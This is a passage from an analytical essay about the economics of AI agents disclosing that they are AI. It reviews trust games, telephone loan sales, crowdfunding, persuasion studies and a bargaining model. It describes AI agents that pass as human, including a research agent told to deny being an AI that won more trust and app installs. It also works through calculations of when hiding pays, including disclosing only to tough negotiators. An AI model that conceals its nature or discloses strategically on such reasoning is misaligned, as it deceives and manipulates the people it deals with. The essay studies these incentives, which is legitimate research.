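A disclosed agent therefore earned about 1.1 points a round less than a hidden agent at the start and about 0.9 more in the second half. If its chance of winning rose steadily in between, it earned more per round than a hidden agent from about round 6 and made up its early losses by about round 10. The break-even point depends on how often selectors facing hidden agents are assumed to invest. It comes at round 8 if they invested in 86% of rounds and at round 11 if they invested in 93%. A deployer that expects to leave the market after five rounds would earn more by not disclosing.

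The advantage probably shrinks after that. In the second half of the 18-round game, hidden agents were chosen half the time, which would earn them about 5.5 points a round if they returned as much as before. A disclosed agent with a 0.54 chance of being chosen would earn only about 0.3 more. Its chance could not have been much higher, because selectors still invested in humans in about 40% of rounds, leaving at most 0.60 for agents.

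Human candidates also earned more than the disclosed agents, even though the agents won more often. Humans returned 12.2 points on average and kept 17.8, so their 0.39 chance of winning was worth about 6.9 points a round, compared with 5.8 for the agents. A deployer trying to maximize profit would want its agent to return less than 19 points, but it is unknown how much less the agent could return before selectors went back to humans.

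### Why did trust recover here but not in 2019?

The most likely reason is that the two games reward generosity differently. A selector who learns that an agent returns 19 points earns more by investing in it and cannot exploit it, because the agent decides how to split the money. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who learns that a partner will cooperate can earn more in that round by defecting. Karpus and colleagues found that people exploited AI partners without mistrusting them, and experience gives such people no reason to change. The algorithm in the 2019 experiment punished prolonged defection, so cooperating with it tended to earn more, but participants had to discover this themselves. A more generous algorithm would not necessarily have increased cooperation, since people cooperated less with Wang and colleagues' always-helpful agents than with humans.

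Freedom to choose partners may have helped, but it is not enough on its own. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026), groups of three divided 12 points in each round, and any two players could agree on a split that left the third with nothing. All 2,234 participants were human, but the researchers presented some of them to the others as AI. In mixed groups, players labelled AI earned 18% less per round than those labelled human, £0.73 against £0.88. The gap did not detectably change over ten rounds, although each group kept the same members and labels.

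All of these players were people, whatever their label, so those labelled AI had no systematic advantage for the others to discover. Jiang and colleagues' agents returned about 7 points more than the humans did, and selectors could see the difference when an agent and a human competed for their money. In the 2019 study, people who thought they were playing a bot never saw how quickly cooperation between humans declined. Experience seems to help a disclosed agent when it treats people better than a human would and they can see that it does.

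In the bargaining experiment, AI-labelled players also received smaller shares in agreements that included them, a disadvantage that Jiang and colleagues' partner-selection game could not show. These smaller shares accounted for 71% of the pay gap, and agreements that left the AI-labelled player out accounted for the other 29%. When players labelled human faced one opponent of each kind, they opened by offering 3.3 points to the human-labelled opponent and 2.4 to the AI-labelled one. In the partner-selection game, the candidate sets the split, so a prejudiced selector can refuse to invest but cannot demand better terms. A disclosed agent that negotiates prices might win its customers back and still get worse deals from them.

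Godazgar and colleagues also told some groups that the AI was acting on behalf of a human. The gap in those groups was £0.15 a round, about the same as the £0.16 in groups told that the AI was autonomous, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest difference. A deployer therefore can't count on people treating an agent better because they know a human will receive the money.

Language is another difference. The 2019 algorithm could not talk, whereas GPT-4o answered questions and made promises. But the hidden agents did this too and gained little from it over ten rounds, so language alone doesn't explain the recovery. It may have mattered more in Anwar and Georgalos's repeated prisoner's dilemma, where the effect of a short chat was present from the first round of each game and did not fade as participants played more games. Conversation seems to have had an immediate effect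 similar to the one experience had gradually for Jiang and colleagues' agents. When participants could chat before every round, their most common strategy was unconditional cooperation against the AI and tit-for-tat against humans, though these strategies are hard to tell apart because defections were rare.

Finally, the agents responded differently to distrust. The 2019 algorithm became less cooperative when people defected, whereas GPT-4o returned about 19 points no matter how often selectors had passed it over, so every investment in it provided the same favourable evidence. An agent that learned from its earnings might return more to attract selectors, or it might return less to keep more of each investment, as the human candidates did. Because the two experiments differ in all these respects, comparing them can't show which difference mattered most.

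### What if each agent could choose?

Jiang and colleagues labelled either all the agents in a group or none of them, so the agents never chose whether to disclose. The break-even calculation therefore compares a market where every agent is labelled with one where none are. An agent deciding for itself would face different payoffs, which would depend on what the other agents do.

Suppose one agent passes as human while all the other agents in its group carry the AI label. If selectors treat it like any other candidate labelled human, its chance of winning is 0.53 in the first two rounds and 0.39 in the second half. It keeps 10.8 points when it wins, so the disclosure penalty H − A starts at about 1.8 points a round and ends at about −1.6. Passing as human therefore earns more than disclosing at first but less later, even if nobody finds out. The estimate is rough because an agent with a human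 label would still write longer replies and keep its promises more reliably than most humans.

Selectors learn about agents as a group, so the first agents to disclose face their distrust, and agents that disclose later benefit from the good reputation the first ones built. An individual agent would do best to hide that it is AI until others have won selectors' trust. If every agent did this, selectors would never have the experiences that make disclosure worthwhile. A deployer that runs a large share of the agents in a market has more reason to disclose early, because its own agents will receive much of the later benefit.

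A good reputation is also easy to damage when a whole group shares it. Jiang and colleagues point out that the human candidates could have won selectors back by all returning more, but each earned more in the short run by returning less and leaving the generosity to others. Disclosed agents would have the same incentive if their deployers instructed them to maximize earnings. The GPT-4o agents were generous only because they had no such instruction. Given the same prompts, all the other language models that Jiang and colleagues tested returned more than humans did, except a small Mistral model.

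The number of rounds before disclosure benefits an agent therefore depends on its partners' experience as well as its own time in the market. An agent that serves only newcomers always faces the first-round penalty for disclosing, however long it has been operating. An agent that enters a market where people already know disclosed agents to be generous may never face that penalty.

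## What does disclosure cost in sales, fundraising and persuasion?

In Dvorak and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, an agent that always cooperated earned about 9% less when it disclosed that it was an AI. In a field experiment on telephone sales, disclosure reduced sales by about 80%. A sales agent that calls strangers usually talks to each of them only once, so it can't win them over gradually as Jiang and colleagues' disclosed agents did.

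### Selling loans by telephone

Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Frontiers: Machines vs. Humans*, randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to sales calls from a chatbot or a human worker. According to *Are Chatbots Catching Up To Human Salesmen?*, Leeuwis's summary for marketers, the customers were reliable borrowers from an online lender in Asia who had repaid 11 of 12 monthly instalments. The caller offered to renew the loan on promotional terms available for 24 hours.

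The chatbot sold as much as the company's proficient workers, and four times as much as its inexperienced ones, when it did not disclose that it was an AI. When it disclosed this at the start of the call, purchases fell by more than 79.7%, to roughly the level of the inexperienced workers. The same chatbot made both sets of calls, so the drop directly measures H − A, and A was about a fifth of H.

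Leeuwis reports that more than 56% of customers hung up after the disclosure, before hearing the offer. If the remaining 44% had bought at the usual rate, purchases would have fallen to 44% of those made when the chatbot didn't disclose. They fell to 20%, so the customers who stayed on the line bought a little less than half as often as usual. This estimate is rough, because some people hang up on any sales call. Luo and colleagues found that customers who knew they were talking to a machine were curt with it and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

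The timing of the disclosure made a large difference. *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times* (2019), a press release from the publisher, INFORMS, lists two later disclosure points, after the conversation and after the purchase. According to Leeuwis, disclosing after the customer had decided barely reduced sales, while disclosing at the end of the conversation reduced them more, presumably because customers could still back out. Disclosing after the decision is hardly transparent, since the agent already has the sale. Ward and colleagues' definition would still count such late disclosure as deception, because most of these buyers would have refused had they known earlier.

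The lender had a strong incentive to hide that it was using a chatbot. Leeuwis reports that 97% of customers did not recognize it as a machine. With d = 0.03 and A at a fifth of H, hiding is more profitable unless being found out costs the lender more than about 26 times what an average call earns. One annoyed customer rarely costs that much, but a fine might.

The chatbot is older than today's language models and followed a tight script, so the 80% may not apply to a current agent. Customers with more experience of AI also penalized the chatbot less, so the penalty may have shrunk as AI became familiar. But Dvorak and colleagues found no such benefit from familiarity with ChatGPT. *How to Disclose?* (Wang and Liang, 2026) cites a more recent result from logistics. Xu and colleagues found in 2024 that people were less likely to respond to a voice chatbot that disclosed it was AI. Filler words,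 like Duplex's "um", made people more engaged.

### Crowdfunding, where the AI is a tool

Wang and Liang's own study concerns people who used AI to make something, rather than AI agents that deal with customers. In August 2023 the crowdfunding site Kickstarter began requiring creators to state on their project pages how they had used AI. Backers were still dealing with a human creator, so any loss from disclosure reflects their opinion of that person's work.

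Wang and Liang studied 35,832 projects that ended in the year before or the year after the rule. They used a list of AI terms to identify AI-related projects, then compared the change in those projects' funding with the change in other projects' funding. Relative to other projects, AI-related ones raised 39.8% less money after the rule and attracted 23.9% fewer backers. Their chance of reaching their funding goal fell by 5.7 percentage points.

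It is uncertain how much of this fall the disclosures caused. About 1,200 projects disclosed AI use after the rule, but the keyword search would have flagged about 3,000 if it flagged the same share of projects as over the whole period. The 39.8% is therefore an average that apparently includes many projects that disclosed nothing. When Wang and Liang matched disclosing projects with similar earlier ones, their estimate implied a fall of about 63%. The two groups had followed similar trends before the rule, which makes a causal effect more plausible. But the rule came less than a year after ChatGPT's release, and backers may have been tiring of AI projects anyway, or the projects may have been getting worse.

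The wording of the disclosure also mattered. Wang and Liang used a language model and a sentiment-scoring program to classify the disclosures. They then ran four small online experiments in which participants saw one of two versions of a real disclosure and rated their willingness to pledge from 1 to 7. The table converts their funding estimates into percentages, relative to projects without an AI disclosure.

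| Feature of the disclosure | Funds raised, feature weak | Funds raised, feature strong | Willingness to pledge, weak | Willingness to pledge, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI did most of the work | −74% | −88% | 4.6 | 1.9 |
| Specific about how AI was used | −84% | −59% | 3.2 | 4.8 |
| Personal and honest | −86% | −54% | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| Very positive in tone | −71% | −84% | 4.6 | 3.2 |

The funding percentages are too large to be the effect of disclosure alone, because projects that use AI probably differ from the rest in other ways. The differences within each row are more informative, and the experiments found differences in the same direction. Those experiments had only about 40 people per version, and every version disclosed AI use, so they did not measure the effect of disclosing AI use compared with not disclosing it.

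Participants rated the creator's competence at 2.6 out of 7 when they read that AI had done most of the work, and at 5.8 when they read that it had only helped. Enthusiastic wording made them suspect that the creator was exaggerating what the AI could do. An agent that sells by itself has no human author whose effort a customer might discount, so there is little reason to expect the same 39.8% loss. The advice on wording might still apply, since a customer could also want to know what an agent does and distrust an enthusiastic description of it.

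### A week with a hidden agent

In romance-baiting scams, which depend on concealment, workers spend weeks befriending a stranger by text before steering the victim to a fake investment site. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders, many of them trafficking survivors whom the gangs had forced to do this work. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onward said they used ChatGPT daily, mainly to polish, translate or draft messages that a worker then pasted into the chat. None described agents conducting the whole friendship. The insiders said the main obstacle was cost, because trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for a model.

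The researchers then tested whether an agent could do the job. Twenty-two volunteers texted two partners for seven days, believing that both were people. One was a university employee with six hours of training, and the other was an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o and told to deny being an AI. The agent split its replies into short bursts, added small typos, waited before answering and restarted conversations that had gone quiet.

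Participants trusted the agent more than the human (p = 0.007 for the overall score). The gap was clearest in emotional trust, while the difference in perceived reliability was not statistically significant. Participants also sent the agent most of their messages. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app, and 46% complied with the agent's request and 18% with the human's.

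Those percentages correspond to 10 people and 4 people. Depending on how many complied with both partners, an exact test on the counts would give a p-value between 0.03 and 0.18. The agent also recommended a productivity app while the human recommended a puzzle app, and some participants may have wanted the productivity app more. Ten of the 32 people who enrolled dropped out. The human partners lacked real scammers' experience and fear of punishment, so the agent faced weaker competition than it would in a scam compound.

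Gressel and colleagues found that a hidden agent can outperform a human, but they did not test a disclosed agent and so did not measure H − A. A disclosed agent might still have earned some trust, since they cite research showing that people form deep bonds with chatbots. But it would have had more trouble getting people to believe its backstory, and a scam that depends on the victim believing in a rich, attractive friend loses most of its persuasive power once the friend discloses that it is an AI. The male persona in the study was a freelance software engineer from Mumbai, and one participant who had briefly suspected an AI came to believe the persona was a homesick coder working from home.

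### Labels on arguments

Disclosure reduces an agent's persuasiveness much less when the agent is arguing about public policy. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, had 1,601 Americans read a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some readers that an expert AI had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. The messages raised support by 9.7 points out of 100 on average. The increase was 1.0 point smaller with the AI label than with the human label, but this difference was not statistically significant. The increase was practically the same with the AI label as with no label.

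The experiment couldn't rule out a modest penalty. The confidence interval for the comparison with a human expert includes losses of up to 2.9 points, nearly a third of the average effect. Among readers who believed the label they saw, the estimated loss was 1.8 points (p = 0.063), and older readers reacted more negatively to the AI label. The data are from July 2024.

Earlier studies had conflicting results. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes one in which people found arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as written by AI, and another in which people thought an AI adviser was less competent but were just as willing to use its advice. These results are easier to reconcile if people's opinion of a message differs from its effect on them. Gallegos and colleagues measured support before and after reading because ratings of a message's quality don't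 reliably predict whether it changes minds.

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested an AI label in live conversation. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults chatted with GPT-5.6 Terra, which argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent one. The test ruled out a label effect larger than 3.7 points in either direction. Revealing the chatbot's persuasive purpose and instructions, however, roughly halved the increase in support.

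But participants learned almost nothing from the label, since 98–99% of those who didn't see it still said afterwards that they had been talking to an AI chatbot. The experiment therefore shows that reminding people they are talking to an AI doesn't make it less effective, which is useful to a firm whose chatbot is obviously a chatbot. It can't show what an agent would lose by disclosing to partners who had taken it for a person.

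*Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to that comparison. It found that conversations with a language model weakened belief in conspiracy theories even when people thought the model was human, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr summarize the effect as similar whether people thought they were talking to a human or an AI. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) concludes that chatbots succeed "despite being perceived as AI", which suggests that being perceived as AI carries some penalty, though evidently not enough to cancel the effect.

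### Imitating a human has a cost too

An AI agent passing as human has to write like one, which can make it less persuasive than an AI label would. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared language models with human persuaders, including champion debaters. The models wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. The models were more persuasive than every group of humans, apparently because they made more factual claims in each conversation.

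The researchers then limited the AI to human-length messages at human speed. People rated it as more humanlike, but its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points, from about 14 to about 10, and it lost its lead over debaters who had trained against it. A hidden agent that types slowly enough to be believable might therefore lose nearly a third of its effect. The 4.2-point drop is larger than the 3.7 points that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's test set as the upper limit on how much a label reduces persuasion, though the two experiments used different models and issues. An agent that persuades with facts may well be more persuasive if it discloses that it is an AI and writes at full length than if it hides.

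Hackenburg and colleagues gave people a £1 bonus, then had them chat with Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional canvasser about donating some of it to Save the Children. The AI was instructed to explain concretely what a donation would achieve. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. The study doesn't measure a disclosure penalty, but it shows that a charity appeal can work without a persona with a touching life story.

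Disclosure might even help in some conversations. Wang and Liang cite a study by Chen and colleagues in which disclosure made users of short-video platforms more willing to engage, particularly when they thought the AI was capable. People might also prefer a machine when they are embarrassed, because it won't judge them. The borrowers in Luo and colleagues' study had little to be embarrassed about, since they had paid on time. Someone behind on a loan might find an AI easier to talk to than a human debt collector, in which case the agent should disclose at once.

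### When is the penalty large?

Borrowers could leave the loan calls, which is the clearest difference from the persuasion experiments. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants had to exchange at least two rounds of messages before they could continue the questionnaire, and the researchers acknowledge that their design can't show whether disclosure deters people from talking at all. A label that doesn't affect persuasion during a conversation could still lead most people to avoid talking to a campaign's agent. The near-zero penalties are therefore a reasonable guide for an agent whose partner has come to it with a question, but a poor one for an agent that makes unsolicited calls.

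The penalty for disclosure also depends on whether the message relies on having a human author. "I miss my parents" is false if an AI writes it, while a statistic about drug prices is equally true whoever writes it. Gallegos and colleagues likewise expect a larger penalty for appeals that sound more human than the factual messages they tested.

People's ability to judge quality affects the disclosure penalty less than one might expect. The borrowers had nearly finished repaying a loan from the same lender, so they knew the product well, and most still wouldn't buy from a disclosed chatbot. In persuasion, the penalty is small even though people check very little. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relation between how many of a persuader's claims were false and whether people felt that the persuader had made things up. Being able to judge quality probably helps most when the disclosure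 itself raises doubts about quality, as on Kickstarter, where creators who explained exactly what the AI had done lost less.

Repeated dealings give a disclosed agent time to prove itself. They can also make hiding more profitable, because a hidden agent can use the trust it has built to ask for more, as Gressel and colleagues' agent did on the seventh day. But people who have confided in an agent for months are likely to react far worse to learning that it is an AI than someone who took a single sales call, so L probably grows along with H.

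## Does disclosure pay more or less as agents grow more capable?

The penalties for disclosure measured so far come from particular agents, some of them several generations old. A more capable agent might bargain better, treat people better or pass more easily as human, and these improvements don't all affect the incentive to disclose in the same way. *Fairness and deception in human interactions with artificial agents* (Cimpeanu and Stewart, 2023) presents a model in which whether an agent should disclose can depend on how well it works out what a person will accept. Disclosure can be the better choice for only the less skilled agents or only the more skilled ones, depending on attitudes towards AI.

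### The agent's payoff

The model adds up the payoffs from two ultimatum games, each over a pie of size 1. The person proposes in one game and the agent in the other.

When the person proposes, they offer the agent a share p. The agent accepts with probability f(p), which rises with the offer:

**f(p) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−θ(p − p<sub>c</sub>)</sup>).**

Here p<sub>c</sub> is the offer that the agent accepts half the time, and θ sets how sharply the probability of acceptance rises around that offer. With p<sub>c</sub> = 0.25 and θ = 10, the agent accepts an offer of 0.4 about 82% of the time and an offer of 0.1 about 18% of the time. Its expected earnings in this game are p f(p).

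When the agent proposes, it tries to offer exactly the person's acceptance threshold, q. It succeeds with probability α, which is an accuracy here and not a learning rate. If its estimate is too low, the person refuses. The agent therefore expects α(1 − q) from this game, and a hidden agent's total is

**H = p f(p) + α(1 − q).**

Disclosure changes three things. The person's offer becomes p(1 + c<sub>p</sub>) and their threshold becomes q(1 + c<sub>q</sub>), so c<sub>p</sub> = −0.1 means that people offer a known AI 10% less, and c<sub>q</sub> = −0.1 means that they settle for 10% less from it. The agent may also learn more about a person who knows what it is. Cimpeanu and Stewart assume that disclosure removes a fraction ε of the agent's failures, which raises its accuracy from α to α + ε(1 − α). If ε = 0.1, an agent that was right half the time is now right 55% of the time. A disclosed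 agent's total is

**A = p(1 + c<sub>p</sub>) f(p(1 + c<sub>p</sub>)) + [α + ε(1 − α)][1 − q(1 + c<sub>q</sub>)].**

Finally, let β be the probability that the person knows they are dealing with an AI. (In the social-learning rule, β was the intensity of selection.) The agent's expected payoff is (1 − β)H + βA, or H + β(A − H). This is linear in β, so disclosing to only some of a group of identical partners can't beat both disclosing to all of them and disclosing to none. The agent should always disclose if A is larger than H, and never if A is smaller.

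The model has no discovery and no punishment, so it corresponds to d = 0. It also assumes that people who haven't been told anything behave the same no matter how many agents hide that they are AI.

### When does disclosure pay?

Let P be what the agent loses on the offers it receives, that is, p f(p) minus the same expression with the reduced offer. Subtracting H from A and collecting the terms in α, disclosure pays when

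**ε[1 − q(1 + c<sub>q</sub>)] − α{qc<sub>q</sub> + ε[1 − q(1 + c<sub>q</sub>)]} > P.**

The left side is linear in α, so checking the two extremes is enough. An agent with α = 0 never guesses a threshold correctly while hidden, so it can gain only improved accuracy from disclosing, worth ε[1 − q(1 + c<sub>q</sub>)]. An agent with α = 1 has no failures to remove, so the ε terms cancel and it gains −qc<sub>q</sub>, the amount by which people lower their demands.

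If the gain exceeds P at both α = 0 and α = 1, the agent should disclose at every level of accuracy. If the gain falls short of P at both, the agent should always hide. If the gain exceeds P only at α = 0, the agent should hide once its accuracy rises above some threshold. If the gain exceeds P only at α = 1, the agent should hide when its accuracy is below some threshold.

The table covers two sets of attitudes, both with p = q = 0.4, θ = 10, p<sub>c</sub> = 0.25 and ε = 0.1.

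| | c<sub>p</sub> = −0.10, c<sub>q</sub> = −0.10 | c<sub>p</sub> = −0.15, c<sub>q</sub> = −0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on offers received (P) | 0.057 | 0.085 |
| Gain on offers made, α = 0 | 0.064 | 0.070 |
| Gain on offers made, α = 1 | 0.040 | 0.100 |
| Net effect of disclosing, α = 0 | +0.007 | −0.015 |
| Net effect of disclosing, α = 1 | −0.017 | +0.015 |
| Disclosure pays when | α is below 0.29 | α is above 0.51 |

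In the first column, a poor guesser discloses because it fails often and disclosure prevents a tenth of its failures. As it improves, disclosure prevents fewer failures, and the smaller offers it receives start to outweigh that benefit. In the second column, people accept a quarter less from a known AI, which saves the agent 0.1 on each successful offer. Only an accurate agent makes enough successful offers for that saving to cover its losses.

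In both examples, disclosure changes the payoff by at most 0.017, while a hidden agent earns between 0.33 and 0.93 depending on its accuracy. Even a modest penalty for being exposed matters more than that difference. In the first example, an agent with α = 0.9 earns about 0.015 more by hiding if nobody finds out. If it loses 0.1, a tenth of one pie, when exposed, hiding is better only when the chance of discovery is below about 13%.

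### A reversed sign in the paper

The condition above follows from the paper's payoff equation but differs from the one the paper prints. When Cimpeanu and Stewart differentiate the payoff with respect to β, they write 1 − c<sub>q</sub> where the payoff equation has 1 + c<sub>q</sub>. The reversed sign carries over into the denominator of their accuracy thresholds and into their rule for whether a threshold is a maximum or a minimum. With the printed derivative, hiding would be best at every accuracy in both examples.

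They used these thresholds to map the attitudes under which an agent does better by being honest, so the map is probably also wrong in places. They say that when c<sub>p</sub> and c<sub>q</sub> are both positive, the response to AI is unambiguously positive and an agent should always be honest. But by their own definition, a positive c<sub>q</sub> means that people demand more from an AI. If people offered a known AI 5% more and raised their threshold by 50%, then under the payoff equation any agent with an accuracy above 0.28 would do better by hiding that it is an AI.

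Correcting the sign leaves the same four kinds of outcome but changes which attitudes lead to each. The University of St Andrews still lists the paper as a preprint from December 2023, so a journal version may yet fix the error.

### Does honesty need an accuracy gain?

Disclosure can pay even if it doesn't improve the agent's accuracy, so Cimpeanu and Stewart go too far when they also write that honesty is often preferable, but only if it improves accuracy. With ε set to zero, the condition becomes −αqc<sub>q</sub> > P, which an agent can meet if people lower their thresholds enough. If people offered a known AI as much as they offer a human and accepted slightly less from it, disclosure would pay at any accuracy above zero. It would pay at accuracies above 0.85 with the attitudes in the second example, and never with those in the first.

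The claim does hold when people offer a known AI less and don't lower their thresholds for it. In that case, the only benefit of disclosure is a gain in accuracy.

The definition of ε complicates this slightly. Cimpeanu and Stewart calculate ε from the chance that an estimate falls below the person's threshold, so a lower threshold raises ε even if the agent's estimates don't improve. Setting ε to zero while thresholds fall means the agent's estimates fall too.

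A larger problem is that nobody seems to have measured ε. A disclosed agent could openly ask people what they would accept, but people who know it is estimating their limit have a reason to overstate it. *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool) reports that people playing the ultimatum game gave up money to teach an AI to be fair. A disclosed agent that learns from such people would learn a threshold they had raised in order to teach it.

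The model also omits an obvious fallback, which is to offer an equal split when the agent can't guess a person's threshold. Thresholds in the model never exceed half the pie, so in both examples the person would accept this offer whether or not the agent disclosed that it is an AI, and the agent would keep 0.5. That is as much as a hidden agent with α = 0.83 earns by guessing.

With this option, hiding is better at every accuracy in the first example, because poor guessers no longer have failures that disclosure could prevent. In the second example, disclosure is still better, but only above an accuracy of about 0.82, up from 0.51. The case for disclosure by less capable agents is the weaker of the two results because it depends on poor guessers continuing to guess.

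### What are people's actual attitudes?

The values of c<sub>p</sub> and c<sub>q</sub> in these examples are illustrative. In Dvorak and colleagues' ultimatum game experiment, c<sub>p</sub> was about −0.06 and c<sub>q</sub> about +0.01. If we put their participants' offers and thresholds into the model and keep θ, p<sub>c</sub> and ε as before, an agent gains from disclosing only if α is below about a third. An agent that could fall back on an equal split should hide that it is an AI, whatever the accuracy.

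In other studies, people mostly offered a known AI less than a human, or at least no more. In Fu, Hanaki and Wang's *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (2026), people bargained in real time with either a human or a GPT-based agent, over up to three rounds of alternating offers, and human proposers offered more to humans. Ozkes, Hanaki and colleagues, in *Ultimatum Bargaining*, found that people generally didn't distinguish between human and algorithmic opponents. At the other extreme, players in Godazgar and colleagues' three-person game who faced one opponent of each kind offered the AI-labelled one 20% to 28% less. With a 28% cut in the two-player model, the agent would lose 0.156, and disclosure wouldn't be worthwhile at any level of accuracy unless people also lowered their thresholds by more than 39%. But c<sub>p</sub> is probably smaller in a two-player game, because a proposer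 in the three-player game needs only one of the two opponents to agree. The gap was indeed smaller, about 0.5 points instead of 0.8, when both opponents had the same label.

Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2026) found similar results on a larger scale in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of psychological and behavioural responses*, which covers 162 studies in which people dealt with a human or with an agent that performed equally well. People behaved less prosocially towards agents, but they generally trusted them about as much as humans and performed about as well with them on joint tasks. The search for studies ended in February 2024, so few of those agents can have resembled today's.

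Thresholds are harder to determine, and they matter more as agents improve, because a perfectly accurate agent gains from disclosure only if c<sub>q</sub> is negative. It was clearly negative in some early experiments with computers. In *Money talks*, a brain-imaging study with 28 participants, people rejected 34% of proposals from humans and 18% of proposals from a computer. An agent making proposals to people like these would have had good reason to disclose that it was an AI.

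People seem to be less lenient toward language models acting for someone than toward humans. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) asked 2,658 people in Britain and the United States how socially appropriate various decisions were, and paid them for matching the most common answer. Participants thought it more appropriate to reject an offer from a language model than the same offer from a human. The study measured opinions about norms rather than decisions about money, but Niszczota and Antoniou also cite an experiment by Borthakur and colleagues in which people were more likely to reject a disadvantageous offer from an AI and reported more negative feelings about it.

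One likely reason for the change is that nobody earns anything when a laboratory computer makes a low offer, so responders have nobody to resent. That can't be the whole explanation, because Fu and colleagues found that responders became more willing to accept unfair offers from an AI when another human might benefit from its earnings. If that result holds up, a deployer could lower c<sub>q</sub> by disclosing whom the agent works for as well as that it is an AI. However, Godazgar and colleagues found little sign of such a benefit when they described an AI as a person's delegate.

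### Repeated favours

A one-off ultimatum is a poor model of a long relationship, so Cimpeanu and Stewart also analysed an indefinitely repeated *donation game*. In each round, each player decides whether to pay a cost C to give the other a larger benefit B. The person stays in the relationship only if they receive at least a share q of the players' total earnings. The agent wants at least half, so the person's share has to be between q and 0.5.

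The agent's strategy consists of four probabilities of helping, one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Cimpeanu and Stewart build on a 2012 formula by William Press and Freeman Dyson that lets one player fix a relationship between the two long-run payoffs whatever the other player does. They then calculate the *findability* of a successful strategy, which is the fraction of all four-probability strategies that would keep the person's share in the required range. When B is 1.5 times C and q is 0.4, findability is about 0.01%.

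Disclosure makes successful strategies rarer in most cases. If the person's threshold, q, rises from 0.4 to 0.44 when they learn that their partner is an AI, the range of acceptable shares narrows from 0.10 to 0.06. If q falls to 0.36, the range widens to 0.14. Cimpeanu and Stewart conclude that honesty reduces findability unless people become more accepting of unfairness or generate higher returns from cooperation. The exception for higher returns is puzzling because they also write that findability declines as those returns rise, so the effect of the threshold is easier to trust.

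This result appears to favour hiding only for an agent that finds its strategy more or less at random. Findability measures how many strategies work, not how well they work, and rarity doesn't hinder an agent that can calculate a suitable strategy. The argument for hiding therefore weakens as agents become more capable, and it applies best to a simple learning program that tries things until something works.

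### Inferring what partners want

"More capable" can refer to at least three abilities. The model includes only one of them, inference accuracy (α). Each extra unit of α raises H by 1 − q and A by (1 − ε)[1 − q(1 + c<sub>q</sub>)]. With q = 0.4 and ε = 0.1, A grows faster than H only if people lower their threshold for a known AI by more than a sixth. None of the recent experiments suggests a drop that large, so better inference probably makes hiding more attractive in a one-off negotiation.

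Better inference also lets an agent decide separately for each partner whether to disclose. Suppose it knows each person's threshold exactly, and everyone has the attitudes in the second example and offers 0.4. The agent then does better by disclosing to people whose threshold is above 0.34, because a 25% cut is worth more when the threshold is high, and by hiding from everyone else. An agent that reads people well might therefore admit to being an AI only to the toughest negotiators.

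Language models have so far been weaker at negotiation than their other abilities would suggest. *LLM Rationalis?* compared human negotiators with four leading models. The humans adapted smoothly and inferred their opponent's position and strategy, while the models stuck to their anchors.

An agent's acceptance rate is a misleading measure of this skill, because an agent can get almost any deal accepted by giving enough away. In Dvorak and colleagues' ultimatum game, ChatGPT made higher offers than people did. Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had humans, language models and purpose-built statistical agents trade coloured chips whose value to each player was private. The later version, *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026), reports that the language models tended towards conservative trades, while the statistical agents made aggressive proposals that others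 frequently rejected, and still earned the most. In the model, an agent's offers either fail or match the threshold exactly, so α can't distinguish an agent that reads people well from one that offers them more.

### Being a better partner

An agent can also improve by treating people better, such as by making fairer offers or keeping more of its promises. This raises A more than H if partners deal with agents repeatedly and can compare them with humans. Jiang and colleagues' selectors gave humans some of the credit for hidden agents' generosity, but credited disclosed agents directly. In the ultimatum model, such experience would gradually raise c<sub>p</sub> and lower c<sub>q</sub>. Cimpeanu and Stewart expect attitudes to shift with agents' behaviour, but they take attitudes as given in their condition for honesty.

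The benefit of disclosure depends on how other agents behave, because people form attitudes toward AI in general. Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, tested ten leading language models as proposers. Four were consistently more generous than humans. Only five offered more in the ultimatum game, where the other player can refuse the offer, than in the dictator game, where the other player must accept it. The other five apparently ignored the risk of refusal. Someone who learns only that their partner is an AI could be facing any of these models. A generous agent would gain more from disclosing which model it is, if that model has a good reputation and people believe the claim.

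Being easy to deal with reduces the penalty more directly. The agent in the model rejects low offers, so it loses 0.057 when people cut their offers from 0.4 to 0.36. If it accepted every offer, it would lose only the 0.04 difference. Disclosure would then benefit the agent at any accuracy short of perfect in the first example, and at every accuracy in the second.

People who know that an agent will accept any offer have no selfish reason to offer it more than a token amount. ChatGPT accepted lower offers than people did, but participants in Dvorak and colleagues' study, who never saw its responses, offered it only 6% less. They might have offered much less after repeatedly seeing it accept low offers. An agent that passes as human is safer in this respect, because people will offer it what they think a human would insist on.

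### Passing as human

An agent that passes more easily as human has a lower d. A lower d leaves A unchanged but makes hiding more advantageous whenever H is greater than A.

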